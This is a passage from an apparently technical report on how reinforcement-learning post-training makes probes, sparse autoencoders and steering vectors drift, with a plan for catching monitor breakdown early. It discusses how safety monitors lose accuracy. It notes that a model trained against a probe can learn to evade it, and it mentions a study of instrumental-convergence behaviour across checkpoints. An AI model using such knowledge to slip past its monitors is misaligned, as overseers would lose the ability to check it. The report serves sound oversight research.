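Reward also flattens while the weights keep changing, so a flat reward curve is no evidence that a frozen tool is safe from further drift. With $B = 1.70$, the model has made 91% of its total gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, 97% at eight times and 99% at sixteen times. In a run that ends at sixteen times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the second half of the compute contributes about 2% of the gain. If each step uses about the same compute, that half also contains half the updates.

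The fit excludes early training, the phase that most tool experiments have covered. In roughly the first 1,000 steps of the smaller runs, the pass rate rose almost linearly before it began to follow the sigmoid. If steps in these papers are roughly comparable, the 250-step SAEPO run and the main 600-step run by Du and colleagues would both have ended within that phase. Activations may also behave differently early and late in training.

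The extrapolation covers only a doubling of compute, while a 7,400-step run is about 30 times as long as a 250-step SAE test. Khatri and colleagues found that short runs can be misleading even about reward, since some recipes that looked better at small budgets ended with lower ceilings. The ranking of two recipes by how much they damage a probe could reverse in the same way.

Performance outside the training distribution can depart from the curve. When batches were small, the pass rate on held-out training questions kept improving while scores on outside benchmarks stalled. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) fitted related curves to RL runs on mathematics alone and on mathematics with programming. How well the curves predicted later performance depended on the training mixture and the subject of the test.

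### How much RL frontier models receive

Published figures for post-training range from a fraction of a percent to more than 100% of pretraining compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 used 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours for post-training, or 0.2%. For DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 147,000 GPU-hours of RL, about 5% of the pretraining figure. The textbook also reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from November 2025, trained with RL for four weeks on 200 GPUs. That is about 134,000 GPU-hours if the GPUs ran continuously.

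*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a coding agent made by "scaling reinforcement learning 20x further on the same pretrained model" as its predecessor. It says post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. By comparison, R1's RL would have needed about 18 times as many GPU-hours to match the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3.

Cursor does not name the base model in the announcement or disclose GPU-hours, update counts or whether it used a KL penalty. The ratio alone doesn't show how large the run was, since a small base model takes little compute to pretrain. The ratio also covers all post-training, although Cursor attributes the improvement to RL. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL" on an open base model. That category may include continued pretraining, which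 Cursor used for Composer 2, so RL's share may be lower than 85%.

Other developers appear to use much less compute for RL relative to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Qwen's post-training uses around 5% of its pretraining compute and that Google probably used less than 5% on post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. These are analysts' estimates, not the companies' own figures. Khatri and colleagues, citing OpenAI and xAI, report that RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

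Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If so, a tool fitted on that base model could in principle have stayed in use through several generations of increasingly heavy RL. How far each generation drifted from the base model would depend partly on whether its training restarted from that model or continued from the previous generation.

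Shares measured in GPU-hours overstate RL's arithmetic, because generating answers uses chips less fully than pretraining does. For its cost estimate, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric mean of each range, a GPU-hour of RL involves between a seventh and a half as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining. R1's 5% of GPU-hours would then be roughly 1–2% of pretraining FLOP.

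Company-wide budgets are an even worse guide to drift. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so most of that money did not change the weights of any released model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling thin, and there is even less data on how that scaling changes a model's internals.

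### What agentic training adds

In agentic RL, a model completes a task over many turns. In each turn, it writes an action, such as a search query or a line of code. Software runs it and adds the result to the model's context before the next turn. A checker may reward the outcome, the individual actions or both. The travel-planning agents in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) could make up to 60 tool calls per task in a context of 30,000 tokens.

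Tool outputs, such as error messages, web pages and file listings, contain text that the model did not write. Developers usually exclude those tokens from the RL loss, but the model still has to process them. A probe fitted on ordinary questions can fail on such text even if the weights have not changed. To separate this failure from drift, an experimenter has to run the starting model on the same transcripts. If the old probe fails on the starting model too, the unfamiliar text is at least part of the cause.

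Long tasks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will flag about 45% of harmless 60-action tasks at least once, assuming independent errors. A small loss of accuracy per action can therefore make a monitor unusable on long tasks.

The agent Composer 1.5 learned during RL to write a summary when its context runs out and continue from there, sometimes several times on a hard task. If the summary omits something the model encountered earlier, such as an instruction not to delete files, a probe that reads the current activations may miss it, and refitting the probe would not help.

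Training environments vary widely. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, and OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its ChatGPT agent. One common way to build coding tasks is to take a real bug and its fix from a public repository and keep the pair only if the fix makes a failing test pass. The test then serves as the reward.

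Changing the training mixture can change which abilities a model keeps. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice for 200 steps, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The share of problems in CodeContests, a programming-contest dataset, that the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose in one run and fell in the other. Evidence about an interpretability tool from a mathematics-only run may therefore transfer poorly even to a run that is 90% mathematics.

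Rewards for actions can also change what a probe's score predicts. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read from an agent's hidden states whether a task needs a tool, even when the agent fails to act on that information. RL that rewards good tool use could close this gap, which would make a high score from the same probe a better predictor of a tool call.

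Multi-task training can also be split across several runs. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then trained one unified model to match the experts' output probabilities on text that the unified model generated. The RL updates changed the experts, while the unified model was trained with a distillation loss that constrains its outputs but not its activations. To find out whether a base-model probe works on the unified model, a developer has to test it on that model, because a test on an expert leaves out the distillation stage.

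### Tools applied to agents and heavily trained models

Academic agentic runs are so small that even a successful test on one would provide little evidence about frontier training. The travel-planning agents trained on 1,000 tasks for five passes in batches of 32, which is about 156 steps if each batch contained 32 tasks. An 8-billion-parameter agent in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) took about 288 GPU-hours to train. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained only a LoRA adapter, with about 40 million parameters, for 55 hours on one GPU.

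*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B with those of a version that other researchers had trained with RL to call tools. It uses a crosscoder, which is an SAE for two models at once. The crosscoder encodes both models' activations on the same text into one list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own set of directions. In the main variant, Shportko and colleagues reserved some features for the RL-trained model and some for the base model, and left the rest shared.

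The RL-trained model's tool score rose by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82) when a single feature reserved for that model was strengthened by a factor of 32. This is the best result from several settings tried on the same 40 prompts, so it is probably somewhat high. The scoring is also lenient, because a response counts as correct if the tool it names roughly matches any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the task.

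The experiment cannot show whether RL created this feature. In a crosscoder without reserved features, features weighted towards the RL-trained model were mixed in with all the others. Shportko and colleagues attribute the clean separation in the main variant to the partition they imposed. They also found that penalising the reserved features pushed part of the tool-use signal back into the shared ones, so the RL-specific part was not fully isolated.

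They also found that replacing the RL-trained model's activations with a crosscoder's imperfect reconstructions raised the model's tool score from 19% to an average of 50% across 48 crosscoders. The size of the gain was almost unrelated to reconstruction error (a correlation of 0.08). The low starting score may partly reflect a limit of 200 tokens per response, which could cut off a model that reasons before calling a tool. Whatever the cause, reconstruction error was a poor guide to how the model behaved on reconstructed activations, which matters for judging old dictionaries.

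None of this tests whether a tool trained only on the base model still works after RL, because the crosscoders were trained on both models. The natural follow-up would be to train an SAE on Qwen2.5-3B alone and apply it unchanged to the RL-trained version.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) comes closer to a working monitor. Just before each action, it passes the agent's activations through existing SAEs, and new probes trained on the resulting features predict whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. New probes can hide damage to an old SAE, because if training has made half the features misleading, a new probe learns to use the other half. Good accuracy then shows that the SAE still carries useful information, but its feature labels may be wrong.

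Among large developers, Qwen has made the clearest public recommendation about reusing base-model SAEs after post-training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is its open collection of SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. In the model card for one of them, *SAE Res Qwen3.5 9B Base W64K L0 50*, Qwen describes using base-model SAEs on post-trained checkpoints as "also reasonable" in most situations. The closest published support is the 250-step SAEPO measurement on Qwen3-1.7B, which is weak evidence for a recommendation that covers fully post-trained models.

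The card for *SAE Res Qwen3.5 27B W80K L0 50* gives the same advice, but its example code loads Qwen3.5-27B instead of a checkpoint labelled "Base". This suggests that Qwen fitted the SAE after post-training. If so, its success on Qwen3.5-27B would show that a refitted SAE works, but would not be evidence for or against the card's advice.

The same caution applies to any developer that reports using probes or SAEs on a frontier model without saying which checkpoint it fitted them on. Cursor's announcement of Composer 1.5 mentions no interpretability tools, and outsiders cannot run the test without access to the activations.

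The next table compares runs whose RL budgets are at least partly public. The last column counts only tools carried over from an earlier checkpoint.

| Trained model | Parameters | Amount of RL | Known test of an older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-planning agent | 7B | About 156 steps | None known |
| Agentic Qwen3-8B | 8B | About 288 GPU-hours (H200) | None known |
| Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics | 14B | 200 steps | None known |
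| Qwen3-1.7B with SAEPO | 1.7B | 250 steps | SAE from the base model |
| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code | 7B | 2,400 steps | Frozen binding probe |
| Nemotron, second version | 1.5B | 3,000 steps, about 16,000 GPU-hours (H100) | Reflection vector from the starting model (Nemotron version not specified) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17B active | 7,100 steps, 50,000 GPU-hours (GB200) | None known |
| 8B model in the scaling study | 8B | 7,400 steps, 100,000 GPU-hours (GB200) | None known |
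| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 32B | About 134,000 GPU-hours | None known |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 147,000 GPU-hours (H800) | None known |
| Composer 1.5 | Not disclosed | Post-training compute above that of pretraining | None disclosed |

Every model in this table with a known test has at most 7 billion parameters, and none of them went through agentic RL. Testing Olmo 3.1 Think 32B would be the most practical way to close part of this gap, since its weights are open and its RL budget approaches R1's.

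### Reasons to expect more drift

The direct evidence for continuing drift is the Olmo probe, whose accuracy fell at every checkpoint up to step 2,400. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted three times as many steps. It had no KL penalty, which they describe as consistent with reports on other large runs.

Agentic tasks may also require a larger change in behaviour. In the theory behind *RL's Razor*, the smallest possible KL divergence for a task is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the starting model's chance of success. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row and the starting model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of success is about one in a million, and the minimum divergence is $20 \times \ln 2 \approx 13.9$, compared with 0.69 for a single such decision. Averaged over a 30,000-token transcript, this is less than 0.0005 per token. A developer who logs only this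 average could easily overlook the change, although it might be large at the 20 tokens where the decisions fall.

Training can also lead a model to solve problems in ways it seldom used before. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from both Qwen3-14B-Base and its RL-trained version, then sorted them by strategy. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. These strategies may not have been new, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples. Either way, a tool fitted on the base model's own solutions would have had few if any examples of them.

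### Reasons to expect little drift

The main reason for optimism is that RL may mostly reuse what pretraining built, as steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues suggest. Cheng and colleagues found that their RL-trained model used 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, as one would expect if training mostly favours existing strategies. They also prove that RL can produce such shifts by changing only how often a model chooses each strategy. However, the proof assumes that the features the model computes from a question stay fixed during training, so it cannot be evidence that they stay fixed.

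Reusing base-model tools is also more likely to work for mathematics than for agentic work, because pretraining data probably contains few long records of someone operating a browser or recovering from a failed command. The probe for tool need shows that some relevant information is available in agents, but it was trained on those same agents, so it doesn't show how much of that information was already in the base model.

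Much of the extra compute may go into larger batches and longer transcripts, which increase the compute per update, rather than into more updates. If average transcript length grows in proportion to the number of updates completed, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates.

If features in long runs strengthened mostly at the start, as in the main run by Du and colleagues, a tool that still worked after the first few hundred steps would also probably keep working later. However, that run gave mixed evidence of early saturation, and no one has published such measurements for a run as long as 7,400 steps.

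### Reward information and distance moved

A more theoretical argument for little drift is that rewards are sparse. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. If the 100,000-hour run used 15 million answers, its checker supplied at most 15 million bits, whereas 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each hold 128 billion. This gap suggests, but does not prove, that RL changed the model only slightly.

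The conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of bits limits how many outcomes the rewards can distinguish, not how far apart those outcomes are. For example, one bit is enough to choose between leaving a model unchanged and rotating its residual stream by 90 degrees.

Rewards can even move the weights without carrying any information about the task. Suppose the checker flips a coin for each of 16 answers. Unless all the flips agree, GRPO turns the results into nonzero advantages, and the optimiser changes the weights. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for one question is proportional to

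$$\sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the text of answer $i$, treated here as a single outcome. The reward determines only the numbers $A_i$. The text determines the direction of each gradient, which can involve nearly every weight in the model.

How much the weights change over training depends on the size of each step and on how closely the directions of successive steps align. Khatri and colleagues report using AdamW with a learning rate of $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. AdamW rescales gradients so that each weight usually moves by at most about $\eta$ per step. For $T = 7{,}400$ steps and a square weight matrix with $n = 4{,}096$ rows and columns, the table gives two idealised extremes for the change in the matrix's output, relative to the length of its input activation.

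| How updates combine | Change in each weight | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random signs | $\eta\sqrt{T} \approx 0.00004$ | $\eta\sqrt{Tn} \approx 0.003$ |
| Same signs every time, matched to the activation | $\eta T \approx 0.004$ | $\eta T n \approx 15$ |

In the random case, the output changes by 0.3% of the activation's length, which would hardly affect a frozen probe. In the aligned case, it changes by 15 times the activation's length, which would overwhelm the matrix's original output. The aligned change is about 5,500 times larger, although both cases have the same number of answers and therefore the same maximum number of reward bits.

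Real updates fall somewhere between these extremes, and multi-task training could shift them either way. Gradients from different environments may cancel where the tasks conflict, but they add up where every environment rewards the same habit, such as writing tool calls in a fixed format or checking a result before submitting it. A frozen tool that reads a direction involved in such a habit is therefore likely to face more drift than one that reads a property no environment rewards.

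## Measurements that would show a breakdown early

Developers can't predict from theory or the published curves how long a particular tool will keep working in a particular run, so they have to keep testing it during training. Researchers have published the necessary methods separately, and one team could combine them in a single long run. The overhead looks manageable, since Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide drawn from runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that logging a model's internals throughout training adds about 9%.

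### What to record

The plan needs a saved copy of the starting model, the old tools and a fixed set of labelled test examples. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, for instance after 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. Eight checkpoints on this schedule reach step 6,400. Some should also come before step 50, because most of the feature strengthening that Du and colleagues measured had happened by their first checkpoint, at that step.

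| Measurement | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| AUC of the old probe and of a refitted one | The old direction no longer works, or the information has become harder to read |
| Direction stability at every layer | A rotation that has not yet affected the AUC |
| Separation of the old probe's scores | Growing overlap between the two classes |
| Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | Missed cases in a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms |
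| Calibration of the old probe | Shifted scores, or a changed link between score and behaviour |
| Reconstruction error of the old SAE and of a new one | A dictionary that no longer fits the activations |
| Steering effect at several doses | A vector that has lost its effect or needs a different dose |

The separation in the third row is the difference between the average scores of positive and negative examples, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. It takes one line of code to compute and, unlike the cosine, accounts for how much the activations vary along the old direction. Direction stability needs measuring at every layer because Nabi found the lowest cosine near the middle of the network and the largest activation drift at the end.

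Measuring recall at a 1% false-alarm rate requires many negative examples. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, so a developer could use 5,000 and set the threshold so that 50 of them trigger false alarms. Positive examples are usually scarcer, and their number limits how precisely recall can be estimated.

Calibration compares the probabilities a probe assigns with how often the label is actually positive. The standard summary sorts the examples into bins by predicted probability and computes

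$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert q_b - p_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ examples fall in bin $b$, $p_b$ is their average predicted probability and $q_b$ the share that are positive. Duan recorded this error along with the AUC. If a developer uses a probe to predict behaviour, a second calibration check should use behavioural labels, such as whether the model's current answers are wrong. That check catches a direction that has stayed in place while its effect on the model has changed, which every comparison on the original labels would miss.

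The old SAE dictionary's error is hard to interpret without a new dictionary's error to compare it with. Training a new dictionary takes a lot of compute, so a team might do it only at the start, middle and end of the run. At those points, the team should also check whether the labels of the safety-relevant features still match the tokens on which those features are active.

Steering tests should report steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length as well as in absolute units. Otherwise, an old vector could look weak only because activations have grown. Ravulapalli and Chadha used half the activation's length. The tests must also include examples the model already handles correctly, because steering can make those answers wrong. At an early checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, their steering fixed 56 of 298 wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it must also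 have made about 63 of the 102 right answers wrong.

Some measurements need no labels, so a developer can take them much more often. Verma computes the KL divergence between the starting and current models on a fixed batch of neutral text every 25 to 50 steps, and measures the shift in the residual stream at each checkpoint. Measurements on neutral text could miss changes in a particular concept, so the batch should also include the probes' own test prompts.

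### Comparing frozen and refitted scores

A growing gap between the frozen and refitted scores is a reason to refit the probe or try label-free realignment. If both scores fall together, the developer has to look for the information at another layer or token position, or accept that the model no longer represents it in a linearly readable form.

Mixed results are likely, as in the Olmo programming run, where refitting recovered only about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between the two scores does not cleanly separate rotation from lost information. The refitted probe also has limited training data, which could lower its score even if the information were fully present.

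A gap can also open between a refitted probe and the old one without the old one getting worse. Supervised fine-tuning made binding much easier to read in OLMo-2-7B. If RL did the same for some other property, a refitted probe would improve while the old one performed as well as when it was built.

### Separating changed weights from changed writing

RL changes what a model writes, so a probe's results on the model's answers reflect both the new text and the new weights. The main control is therefore to give every checkpoint identical text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for output probabilities in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They saved reasoning traces written by the starting model, fed them to each later checkpoint and recorded the probability of every token. The same forward passes can supply activations for probes and SAEs.

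Fixed text alone isn't enough, because a heavily trained model might never write anything like its starting model's reasoning. A probe could work on the old traces and fail on the new ones it is supposed to monitor. Each checkpoint should therefore also be tested on fresh answers it wrote itself, and the starting model should read those answers too, which gives four scores. The invented example below shows the average scores of an old probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on answers from before and after RL.

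| | Read by the starting model | Read by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by the starting model | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Answers written by the trained model | 2.8 | 2.9 |

When each model is run on its own answers, the score rises from 2.0 for the starting model to 2.9 for the trained model. The trained model's answers score 2.8 when run through the starting model, so the change in the answers accounts for 0.8 of the rise and the change in the weights for only 0.1. A developer who made only the first comparison might mistake the rise for drift in the activations.

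The probe may still be wrong about the new answers. Suppose human graders disagree with it and find them less sycophantic than the old ones. Drift cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the probe gives nearly the same score on the starting model's activations. More likely, the old direction also responds to some feature of the new writing style that was rare in the probe's training data. Realignment would not fix this, because it maps the new activations back to old ones that give the same misleading score. The developer would need to label some of the new answers and train the probe on them.

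### Controls for noise and for RL itself

Duan fitted each probe five times on random subsamples containing 85% of the training examples. A developer can do the same during a long training run, reusing the same five subsamples at every checkpoint so that differences between checkpoints don't come from the choice of data. The spread of the five results shows how much the fit depends on its training examples. It understates the total uncertainty because all five probes share one test set, so the developer should also resample the test examples.

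Random directions provide a baseline for steering tests. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's earliest test on Pythia-1.4B, a vector pointing towards the probe's answer fixed 3 of 324 errors, and a random vector of the same length fixed 5. At the end of pretraining, the first vector fixed 174 of 271 errors and the random one fixed 21. Without the random vector, a developer could credit the probe's direction with corrections that any large disturbance would produce. Directions built from unrelated labels provide a similar baseline for direction stability. In Tsatsos's experiment, they rotated about as much as the safety directions did.

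Finally, a matched supervised run would show how much of the damage is specific to RL. It would start from the same weights and use the same questions, but train the model to imitate correct answers from another source. Comparing checkpoints with the same accuracy on the new task would show which method does less damage for the same gain. Comparing checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model would show whether RL disturbs the activations more than supervised training does when both have changed the outputs equally. Comparing checkpoints at the same step count would not be very informative if the two methods change the model at different rates.

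### A warning 1,300 steps ahead

Suppose a probe starts with a class separation of 4. One minus the cosine between its direction and that of a probe refitted after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps is 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. These invented readings rise by 0.0002 per step. The table extends that trend and applies the Gaussian formula for a rotated probe to all the values, assuming that the true separation stays at 4 and that the noise is equal in every direction.

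| Step | One minus cosine | Separation of old scores | Frozen AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.9977 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 3.92 | 0.9972 | 94% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 3.84 | 0.9967 | 93% |
| 400 | 0.08 | 3.68 | 0.9954 | 91% |
| 800 | 0.16 | 3.36 | 0.9913 | 85% |
| 1,600 (forecast) | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.9728 | 65% |
| 2,130 (forecast) | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.9477 | 49% |

By step 800, the AUC has fallen by only 0.006. With 150 test examples per class, its standard error is about 0.004, so the fall is hard to distinguish from noise. But if the trend continues, the fall will reach 0.05, Duan's threshold for a large drop, near step 2,100.

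The cosine gives an earlier warning because the AUC barely changes while the classes remain far apart. At the start, a 0.01 drop in cosine lowers the AUC by about 0.0002. Near step 2,100, the same drop lowers it by about 0.003, roughly 15 times as much. A developer who watches only the AUC would see almost no change for 800 steps and then an accelerating decline, even though the cosine had been falling at a constant rate.

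However, the cosine can raise false alarms. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of 33 degrees, and Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35 degrees that barely changed the AUC. The separation of the old scores is a useful second check because it also falls early, but only if the rotation brings the classes closer together relative to their spread. In the example, the separation had dropped by 0.64 at step 800, about three times its standard error with 150 examples per class. If the cosine had fallen to 0.84 but the separation had stayed near 4, the developer could have kept the probe and continued monitoring it.

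Recall also falls earlier than the AUC. By the time the AUC has dropped 0.05, the monitor catches half the positives instead of 95%. These recall figures apply only if the developer resets the alarm threshold at every checkpoint. If the developer keeps the original threshold and the midpoint between the two classes stays in place, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 2.2% by step 800.

### Fitting the drift curve

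The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Three invented series show how different the outcomes can be.

| Shape | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 | AUC down by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.160 | Near step 2,100 |
| Steady movement in one direction | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.160 | Near step 1,800 |
| Levelling off | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.0375 | Never |

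The last series follows $0.04 - 2/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. It never exceeds 0.04, which would lower AUC by about 0.001. At step 100 it equals the straight line, so measuring one early checkpoint is not enough to distinguish a harmless drift from one that will eventually break the probe.

The second series starts at the lowest value and is the first to fail. For a small angle $\theta$, one minus the cosine is about $\theta^2/2$. If training moves the concept's direction steadily one way, the angle grows in proportion to the number of steps, so one minus the cosine grows with the square of the number of steps. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), citing work by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, notes that random updates can move representations by a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps. In that case, one minus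 the cosine grows linearly with the number of steps, at least at first.

Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect steady movement. In 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they found that most weights and output log-probabilities changed almost linearly with RL steps, and they report a similar pattern for activations. If activations move along straight lines, so does the difference between two class means, and one minus the cosine will grow slowly at first and then faster. The straight-line forecast would then be too optimistic because it would underestimate later change.

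The shapes are easy to tell apart when each checkpoint has twice as many training steps as the last. From one checkpoint to the next, one minus the cosine doubles if it grows linearly with steps and rises nearly fourfold under steady one-way movement. In the levelling-off series, the ratio between successive values falls from 1.5 to 1.17 and then 1.07. A developer can calculate these ratios from four checkpoints without fitting a curve.

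$R^2$, the usual measure of fit, is less helpful. Wang and colleagues treat an $R^2$ above 0.7 as strong evidence of linearity. A straight line fitted to the levelling-off series has an $R^2$ of 0.71, yet it predicts 0.23 at step 10,000, where the true curve has reached only 0.04. A high $R^2$ shows that a quantity has mostly moved one way so far, which is weak evidence about where it will go. Their theoretical explanation also gets weaker as the weights move away from the starting model, because its error bound grows.

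#### Testing the forecast on later checkpoints

A forecast is more credible if it correctly predicts checkpoints that were not used to fit it. At step 400, the developer fits the candidate curves and records their predictions for step 800 before taking that measurement. In the example, the straight line predicts 0.16 and the levelling-off curve predicts 0.0375, so the measurement would show which is closer. The developer can then repeat this for step 1,600, which is about 500 steps before the expected failure. The next doubling, at step 3,200, would be too late because the AUC would already be about 0.85. If a forecast places a failure between two scheduled checkpoints, the developer should add more checkpoints in that interval.

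Researchers have tested similar forecasts on the weights themselves. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes RELEX, a method that predicts later checkpoints from the first few.

1. Subtract each weight matrix of the starting model from the same matrix in each early checkpoint.
2. Find the single direction that accounts for most of these changes.
3. Fit a straight line to the movement along that direction, as a function of training steps.
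4. Extend the line to a later step and add the predicted change to the starting weights.

Running an old probe on a model with weights extrapolated this way would forecast the probe's AUC directly, without assuming Gaussian classes. However, the extrapolation keeps only one direction per matrix, so it discards smaller changes that may not affect benchmark scores but could matter to a probe. Wang and colleagues found that weight extrapolation matched ordinary RL when they periodically returned to real training. A developer should likewise replace each forecast with a measurement as soon as the checkpoint exists.

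#### Choosing the horizontal axis

Training steps are a reasonable axis for plotting drift within one run if the batch size, learning rate and tasks stay the same. But with a cosine schedule that decays the learning rate to zero, the first half of the steps accounts for 82% of the summed learning rate, so drift proportional to the learning rate at each step would appear to level off. Plotting drift against the summed learning rate removes this artefact.

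Verma recommends comparing two runs only at the same step. This avoids comparing a short run with a long one, but it still assumes that their steps are equally large. For runs with different settings, the KL from the original starting weights (not from a reset reference model) is a better common axis. Plotting a tool's accuracy against this KL shows how much accuracy the tool loses for a given change in outputs, but predicting when the tool will fail also requires a forecast of the KL. The choice between KL and steps may matter less within a single run. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the KL from the reference model grew gradually during RL on its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, so both measures would probably order those checkpoints similarly.

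#### Breaks in the curve

A new task, a longer answer limit or a reference reset can change the rate of drift, so a curve fitted before the change can't be relied on to predict the drift after it. The developer should measure just before and just after each change, restart the doubling intervals from that point and fit the new stage separately. The measurements should still use the original starting model as the baseline, because a tool fitted on that model is affected by the total drift across all stages.

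A trend can also reverse without any obvious cause. In one of Verma's runs on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average shift of the residual stream was +0.026 at step 50, +0.029 at step 75 and +0.059 at step 100, then −0.086 at step 125. Extrapolating a smooth curve from the first three values would have missed the change of sign, which is a good reason not to rely on three points. Validation scores stayed high, and Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better configuration, though that explanation is speculative. The values measure a shift in average activations, so they don't show whether any concept's direction also reversed.

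### When to refit

Duan set the AUC thresholds for a large drop and for failure before running the full benchmark. This is worth copying because it prevents a team from relaxing its standard once a favourite probe starts to fail. The values may be too lenient, though, and a better threshold is the performance the monitor's users need. In the worked example, a monitor that must catch 90% of positives at a 1% false-alarm rate falls short near step 490, more than 1,600 steps before its AUC would reach the threshold.

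A developer could reasonably refit the probe if the old probe's recall drops below the required level, if the gap between frozen and refitted scores exceeds twice its standard error at two consecutive checkpoints, or if a forecast that has passed at least one held-out test predicts a failure before the next measurement. In the third case, the developer should run the labelled test before refitting, since the forecast could be wrong.

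Verma describes a run in which an automatic stopping rule used entropy, the randomness of the model's outputs, as a proxy. The rule stopped the run at around step 50, when the validation score was 0.586. After the team resumed the run, the score rose to 0.653 by step 70. Cosine is also a proxy, and acting automatically on a low value could lead a team to replace a probe that still works and lose the continuity of its measurements.

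A large set of measurements will also produce false alarms by chance. Four probes at 28 layers and ten checkpoints make 1,120 comparisons, of which about 56 would cross a 5% significance threshold even if nothing had changed. The developer should name in advance the layer that each deployed monitor uses and treat results from the other layers as diagnostic information.

If running labelled tests on every probe is impractical, a predictor can help choose which to check first. Duan trained one on information available before an update, such as the probe's original AUC and the distance between its class means. For types of update left out of training, the predicted changes in AUC had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best prediction from simple averages. For a model left out of training, the advantage was slight (0.67 against 0.64). None of the updates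 was RL, so the predicted ranking might not hold for RL.

After refitting a probe, the developer should plot a separate drift curve for the new one, measured from the checkpoint it was fitted on. The developer should also keep logging the old probe, because replacing its curve with the new one would make the model appear to have stopped drifting. All these scores should stay out of the reward, since a model trained against a probe can learn to evade it.

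### Public checkpoints for a first test

Two series of open checkpoints would allow much of this plan now, without new RL. The better spaced series comes from Olmo-3-7B-Think. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 13 of that model's intermediate RL checkpoints (steps 50, 75, 100, 125, 175, 200, 275, 350, 450, 600, 800, 1,050 and 1,375), along with the final model and the checkpoints from before RL. It scored each one's answers to the same 76 tasks for signs of instrumental convergence, which is the pursuit of sub-goals, such as gaining resources, that would help with almost any final goal. Running frozen probes on the same checkpoints would show whether internal changes coincide with changes in these behavioural scores.

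A team could train probes on the checkpoint from just before RL, fit drift curves to the eight RL checkpoints up to step 350, and predict the drift at the remaining five. That would test extrapolation over a factor of nearly four. Thirteen checkpoints would also give a trend test far more power than the five that Ravulapalli and Chadha had for their refitted probe. Each checkpoint takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran all their measurements on one machine with eight H100 chips and spent most of the time downloading weights.

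The second series, Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, extends to step 2,400. It starts RL directly from a base model, so it is a better test of base-model tools than the Think series, where tools are fitted after supervised and preference training. Running probes for harmful requests or personal data on the RL-Zero series would show whether the binding probe's decline is typical.

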